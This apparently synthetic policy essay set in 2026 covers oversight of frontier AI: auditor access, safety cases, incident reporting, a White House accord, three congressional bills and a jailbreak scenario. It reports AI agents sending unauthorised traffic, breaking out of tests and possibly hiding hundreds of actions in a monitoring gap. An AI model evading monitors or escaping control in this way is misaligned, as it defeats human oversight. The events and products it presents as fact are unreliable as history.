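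Companies have a serious reason to limit access, because an evaluator who has seen their research could take it to a competitor. To reduce that risk in the July pilot, OpenAI accompanied the two researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests dividing sensitive information among several auditors and making them liable for leaks. Anthropic and UK AISI have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems that the public doesn't use. American companies face a further problem with foreign evaluators, because showing them controlled technology could count as an export.

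These precautions limit what an evaluator can take off-site, and a company can apply them without controlling the evaluator's conclusions. When METR tested GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said it had not changed any conclusion because of OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the test as formal oversight. Under a better arrangement, a government office that can keep secrets would receive the full report, and the evaluator could tell the public what kind of information had been withheld.

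Even then, the evaluator could only warn. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking a company and stopping it are separate powers, and that outsiders at most AI laboratories have no power to stop anything. It recommends that each company name the person who can halt a training run or a release, and show that somebody has used or tested that power. For a government, the more urgent question may be whether an evaluator who finds something dangerous can report it directly to officials or must wait for the company's permission.

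### Safety cases

Engineers in other safety-critical industries already write safety cases like those OpenAI requires for its internal jobs with agents. The company writes the case because it knows the system best, and it provides evidence for each step of the argument. A regulator or auditor then tries to find a step that fails, and needs the evidence as well as the document to do this properly.

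Apollo's work at OpenAI will test an argument of this kind by assessing four claims: that training did not encourage a model to subvert its developers, that strong tests do not provoke it to do so, that it has not tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. If the claim about detection is false, the claims about tests and internal use also lose much of their support, because an undetected attempt looks the same as no attempt. METR and Redwood found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring that could have weakened those claims in this way, since agents might have hidden hundreds of actions there.

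A safety case can still fail after a reviewer has checked every step in it, because the company may have left a step out. A long, well-written argument may even make the reviewer more likely to miss the omission. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that anyone who says a system is safe should also have to say what would show that it isn't. If OpenAI named a result that would make it withdraw a safety case, Apollo could look for that result. At level 2 of the auditing proposal, auditors would verify most or all of a safety case, and at level 3 they would verify every important part of it directly.

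### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reports let officials check a company's predictions against what happened. If a company said its agents could not reach the internet and one did, officials learn something that testing had not shown. But the company first has to recognise the event as an incident. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a report by a UN scientific panel, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

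Anthropic's case was similar. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three break-ins, and later a fourth. This suggests Anthropic did not know about them when it negotiated with the Commerce Department in June, so the problem was probably poor monitoring rather than dishonesty. It would have been more useful to require companies to report unexplained activity and regularly search old records, with an outsider checking a sample. A rule requiring them to report confirmed break-ins within days would not have helped in either case.

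Officials may be hearing about only a small share of the incidents. When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That number is an allegation, and it depends on what he counts as an incident. A common definition would let governments compare companies and stop a company from looking safer just because it defines incidents more narrowly.

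Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has noticed but chosen not to report. They need no access beyond what they already see at work, but they do need a safe way to pass it on, because they could lose their jobs and perhaps be sued over trade secrets. thezvi notes that OpenAI ostensibly fired three safety researchers for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but employees who saw this may now hesitate to speak frankly to evaluators the company has invited in.

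An employee can also be wrong or see only part of a decision, so officials need someone who can receive a secret complaint and check it against the company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protected channels for employees. It also proposes that auditors assume the worst about anything a company withholds without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. This would make it harder for a company to benefit from withholding information.

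### The White House accord

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary one-page document with four layers. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, independent auditors and an independent committee to oversee the whole system. The controls cover dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and the companies promised to keep their models from entering computer systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

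At a meeting with the Trump administration on 3 December, the companies accepted deadlines for new oversight measures. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House's statement. Each company is to hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls that monitor its models by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) adds that the internal teams are due by the end of December and that the independent committee should meet by the end of January. President Trump put a new Super Intelligence Force in charge of coordinating federal AI policy.

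The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, not for finishing an audit. An auditor who started on 1 January could complete a level 1 audit within weeks or a few months, but a level 2 audit would take until well into 2027. The order of the deadlines is also odd, since a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards for the auditor to apply. If each company writes its own standards, clean audits of two companies could mean quite different things. Companies also choose and pay their own auditors, unless the administration arranges something else.

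The Force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, seems to want more than this. In October he said that officials were not "just going to sit around" until companies reported that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the power to verify and enforce compliance. To verify compliance, officials would need to see the full reports or at least be able to question the auditors, because if they saw only what a board chose to pass on, they would be trusting the board instead of the chief executive.

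Anthropic might hesitate to report its weaknesses frankly to the Force, because Emil Michael, one of the Force's leaders, wrote the Pentagon memo that treated the company's public criticism as a sign of possible sabotage. Anthropic could more safely share those weaknesses with an auditor independent of both sides, and officials would then have better evidence than the company's word.

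## Should the law let government block a release?

An evaluator who finds a dangerous model can warn people, but someone else has to stop the release. In 2026 US officials did so with export controls and with requests that companies could in theory refuse. Three bills before Congress in early December would give the government explicit power to block a model. A law would make the use of that power easier to predict and challenge. It would also make the power last, and a later administration might use it badly.

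### Three federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It grew out of a longer draft from June, which Trahan supported because of Mythos's hacking abilities, according to the Institute for Law & AI. She outlined a revised version on 19 November, without Obernolte's formal support.

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act the same day. They released a draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act a day later.

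*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and in what a company must show before it releases a model.

| | SAFE | MONITOR | Revised FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
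| Before release | The model must meet government safety standards | The company must get approval | No binding federal safety standard |
| How officials block a model | The Commerce Secretary stops the release | The government refuses approval | The government intervenes against a dangerous model |

In practice, the bills differ in what happens if officials do nothing. MONITOR keeps a model unreleased until the government approves it, while FRONTIER lets the company release it unless officials find a reason to intervene. The July version let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development only if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). SAFE falls between the two, since a company must pass government tests but the Secretary decides whether to block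 the release.

SAFE goes furthest on internal deployment. Its evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff used it, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve or require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

MONITOR would reportedly require a licence for release, which would not have stopped the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face attack. FRONTIER relies more on making developers provide information. The *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the July version required large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use. The revision would add disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

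It is less clear how a company could appeal. SAFE's sponsors promise "due process", but their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't explain whether that means a hearing before the decision, an appeal after it, or both. Hashim and colleagues mention no appeal procedure for the other two bills. Companies can usually ask a federal court to review an agency's final decision even if the statute is silent, but the case may outlast the model's commercial life. A short deadline for the court to rule would help a company more than the right to sue alone.

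SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Any licensing law faces a similar delay. MONITOR's regulator would need staff, criteria and approved testers before it could grant its first licence, so Congress would have to either postpone the requirement or stop all releases until the agency was ready.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. Even if they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override a veto by President Trump. Members of Congress also haven't agreed on the core of a bill, or on whether it should replace state laws, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia,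 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### State laws and California's proposals

California, New York and Illinois already have safety laws for frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that these laws have similar priorities to proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to publish safety frameworks and follow them. State rules also cover incident reports and third-party audits, although the California and New York laws don't provide for independent verification of a company's risk summaries.

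Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares how the June draft behind FRONTIER and the state laws define a critical safety incident. Under the state laws, a model that deceives its developers to get around their controls can count as one. The June draft left that case out, but it allowed an event to count even when nobody had been hurt. If Congress had replaced the state laws with that draft, officials would have gained some early warnings and lost others.

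Trahan's office said the July bill would have overridden the frontier safety laws of all three states (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None of the bills now under consideration would override a stronger state law.

This question matters most in California. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state be able to issue emergency shutdown orders when a catastrophe is imminent, place independent monitors in AI laboratories and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, plans to work on these recommendations with the legislature from January. They think the states are more likely than Congress to act quickly.

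Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, so a Californian shutdown order could cut off a model's users in every state. A company might then have federal permission to run a model that California had ordered it to shut down. This is a reasonable argument for a single national rule, but the public would be worse off if Congress replaced California's power to stop a model with a federal duty to publish a document.

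### Why put the power in a statute?

Schiff argues that companies can't be expected to police themselves because there is "too much profit motive" and "too much of a collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Events in November illustrate the collective action problem. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Google had rolled out four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A careful company loses less by waiting if its competitors have to meet the same standard.

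A statute could also protect companies from officials. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June, no published rule specified what level of jailbreak was unacceptable or what repair would be enough. If a law had defined the danger and required officials to give written reasons, Anthropic could have answered those reasons and a judge could have compared them with the evidence. In the Pentagon case, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because officials had given it no chance to respond before punishing it.

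Clear limits on the power to block might also make companies more candid. In the earlier made-up example, a company that hid a jailbreak expected to lose 30. If it reported the jailbreak, it lost 10 when the government accepted a repair and 40 when officials removed the model. If the chance of removal after a report is *p*, a company that reports loses 10 + 30*p* on average, which is less than 30 when *p* is below two thirds. A law that reserved removal for serious dangers would lower *p* for minor flaws. It would do less to encourage reports of the worst flaws, which officials most need, because removal would still be likely.

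Deadlines are harder to get right, because the law has to specify what happens when one passes. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate each model but let the developer release it if CAISI doesn't finish in time. How well the requirement worked would then depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations by the deadline.

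Suppose six companies each submit four models a year and one team needs 30 days for each review. The team can finish about 12 of the 24. If companies may release a model once the review deadline passes, about 12 models a year reach the public without a complete review. If they must wait for the review to finish, the backlog grows by about 12 a year, and defenders and ordinary users get the models later. A second team would nearly eliminate both problems, so the agency's budget could matter more than which default Congress chooses.

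The institute also suggests that a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. This favours SAFE's design. An advantage of MONITOR's is that if officials rejected a model that an independent organisation had passed, a court would have a second expert opinion to compare with theirs. Under SAFE, the government would set the standard, run the test and decide the result.

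### What the companies want

Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and submit to regular outside review. An outside evaluator who found an imminent danger that the bill covers would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

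Under the draft, the government could block a model only if officials could foresee a risk of disaster in the near future. A disaster would mean over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could halt the model.

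These limits would have protected Anthropic in 2026, when the Commerce Secretary blocked Fable with a letter. Under this draft, the Secretary would have had to go to a judge. Amazon's jailbreak probably would not have met the threshold if, as Anthropic claimed, it revealed only minor flaws that other models could find. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

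Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power could still apply, because the draft concerns the risk of future harm, but officials might find it hard to prove such a risk to a judge before anything has happened. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done but weaker than FRONTIER, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

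On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for independent tests of AI models, backed by a government power to block unsafe ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that his outline also includes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, as well as embedded evaluators. He suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety research.

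The longer wait would be expensive for Anthropic because it uses its own models so heavily, which makes the proposal more credible. But the wait would also slow any competitor about to overtake Anthropic. The company listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so another sudden shutdown would now hurt public investors as well. That month, a group that included the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

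OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, also called for standards to keep people in control as AI approaches superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human intelligence. OpenAI's proposals are less detailed than Amodei's, according to Common Dreams. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity supports a law against handing control of AI development to AI, but warns that fear of self-improvement could lead to bans on useful progress, for example in biomedicine. It is reasonable to distinguish between giving AI control and using it to make progress, but the distinction also suits OpenAI because its models help with its own research.

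Anthropic has a stake in these proposals, but published criteria and a right to go before a judge would be worth having even if it had never lost a model. The high damage threshold and the override of state laws deserve more suspicion, because they would help a company most when officials had good reason to act.

### Large firms and defenders

A licence can protect the companies that already have one. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules designed for laboratories with many lawyers let those laboratories write the rules and shut others out. Audit costs illustrate his concern. A $1 million level 2 audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 2% for one that earns $50 million.

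FRONTIER's sponsors reply in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte) that its duties apply only to developers that spend heavily on AI research. Most start-ups would face no new burden until they had grown. Research spending is also a better test than revenue. The June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so it could have missed a well-funded lab that sold nothing and used its best model internally.

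The delay to defenders is a stronger objection to MONITOR than to the other bills, because a hospital or bank could wait months for officials to approve a harmless model. Congress could reduce this delay by letting companies give the model to vetted defenders during the review. Officials would then have to publish who qualifies, or partner lists would stay as secret as they are now.

### Code as speech, and developers out of reach

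The Bernstein case, about encryption licences, shows how a licensing law could conflict with the First Amendment. The judges objected partly to officials' wide discretion and the lack of court review. The court later withdrew the ruling, but Congress could still avoid both faults with narrow criteria and quick access to a judge, which Anthropic's draft provides most clearly.

It is uncertain whether a model counts as speech. Cryptographers exchange ideas in source code, but nobody reads model weights that way, so a developer who wanted to publish the weights would have a weaker argument than Bernstein had. An order to suspend a paid service looks even less like censorship. But a law that also restricted papers about how a model works would raise the same problem as the Dutch licence for Fouchier's flu research.

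Congress has less power over foreign developers. It can punish a Chinese company that sells AI services in the United States, but it can't stop the company from publishing weights in China for Americans to download. The law would have to stop an American open-weight developer before it published the weights.

Opponents add that China won't wait. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) argues that the voluntary accord the companies signed in September is better than years of slow rulemaking, and avoids a complete stop that would let China catch up. Amodei himself wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Stopping all work for 90 days would use up half of a six-month lead. His proposed wait would use up less, because staff could keep working on the next model, though without the new one's help.

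This is a good argument for short reviews, but it doesn't show that reviews are useless. The most capable models in these events came from a few American companies that are subject to US law. If Chinese open-weight models matched these models, blocking an American model would prevent less harm, and the law should let officials take that into account.

### Could a hostile administration abuse the law?

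Le Pogam also complains that Amodei's plan has a single point of failure, the regulator. He objects that Amodei wrote pages on aligning AI and nothing on aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is hard to dismiss after 2026, because an official who, like Emil Michael, saw public criticism as a warning of sabotage could just as easily find a critic's safeguards inadequate.

Written criteria help less than people may hope, because officials and judges have to interpret them. In the Pentagon case, the D.C. Circuit interpreted "manipulate" to include training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Officials and judges could interpret a phrase such as "unacceptably dangerous" at least as broadly.

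But officials don't need a new law to abuse their power over AI. In June they took Fable offline with an export rule that wasn't designed for that. A new law would protect companies from this only if it ruled out every other way of stopping a model. Otherwise an administration that lost under SAFE or MONITOR could immediately send another export letter. Anthropic's draft would do this by barring every other federal agency from halting a model's development, release or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Congress could adopt that clause without the draft's high damage threshold.

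Licensing individual models, rather than companies, also gives politicians less influence. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies, based on bank charters. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that any company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress itself to approve its right to operate, with renewal every ten years. Members voting on that right would be tempted to consider the company's donations and opinions, whereas a decision about one model can at least refer to that model's tests.

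The law could also fund checks on the auditors and officials who oversee AI companies. FRONTIER's July version would have required the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the audit industry remained independent of AI companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Congress could ask for a similar report on whether officials treated companies equally.

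### Would the laws arrive too late?

Other critics think the bills are too weak and too slow. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently. Casar said Congress "must ban" AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but say its biggest problem is the 18-month delay.

If Trump signed SAFE in June 2027, most of it would take effect 18 months later, in December 2028, and AI models may change a great deal in that time. According to a METR study quoted by Hyperdimensional, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some researchers dispute the study's rigour, partly because Anthropic removed much of the data from the public version. Even at the older pace, the first standards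 might be written for models that were no longer in use.

SAFE's early emergency power only partly answers this. Officials could stop a dangerous model, but the evaluators and standards that would help them recognise one would not be in place until much later. In the meantime, they would depend on companies' reports and on warnings like Amazon's, as they did in June. Congress could shorten the gap by starting incident reports and evaluator access before setting detailed safety standards, since officials don't need to know what a safe model looks like to begin either one.

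### A jailbreak on the third day

Suppose a company releases a frontier model on Monday. At noon on Thursday, a customer reports a jailbreak that makes the model find flaws in software and write code to exploit one of them. Nobody has used the jailbreak in an attack. The company says weaker models can do the same, and officials aren't sure. Assume first that each bill is fully in force.

Under **SAFE**, government evaluators would have tested the model before Monday and would still be inside the company. They could try the jailbreak on harder flaws that afternoon, a test that would have settled much of the argument about Fable. The Secretary could issue an emergency order the same day, but only for what the sponsors call "a serious and immediate danger". If the evaluators found only easy flaws, the order would be hard to justify, and the company could repair its filter while the model stayed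 online. The company would also have to report the jailbreak if it met the law's definition of an incident.

During the law's first 18 months, most of this would be missing. The Secretary could still act on Thursday, but would have no on-site evaluators and no federal standard to apply.

Under **MONITOR**, the company would have needed approval before Monday, based on tests by an independent organisation. That organisation could check whether the jailbreak defeated a safeguard on which the approval depended. If so, officials would have a good reason to reconsider. But requiring approval before release doesn't determine how fast officials must decide afterwards, or whether the model stays online in the meantime. Congress would need to write rules for both into the law, because most jailbreaks are discovered after a release.

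Under **FRONTIER**, the company could have released the model without approval after publishing a report on its capabilities and risks. Under the July version, it would have had 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. If the jailbreak qualified and the clock started at noon on Thursday, the report would have been due at noon on Sunday. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts four kinds of qualifying incident, three of which require no actual harm, so the lack of an attack wouldn't necessarily have excused the company. The penalty was up to $1 million per violation per day, or as much as $10 million for a report ten days late. The Secretary could have suspended the model before Sunday, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and a few easy flaws would not have supported that finding.

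Under Anthropic's draft, officials who wanted the model offline would have to convince a judge that the jailbreak could soon lead to more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. They would spend Thursday afternoon preparing their case. With only the customer's report as evidence, they would probably lose, and the model would stay online over the weekend. If the jailbreak later turned out to enable attacks on hospitals or power stations, criminals would have had those days to use it.
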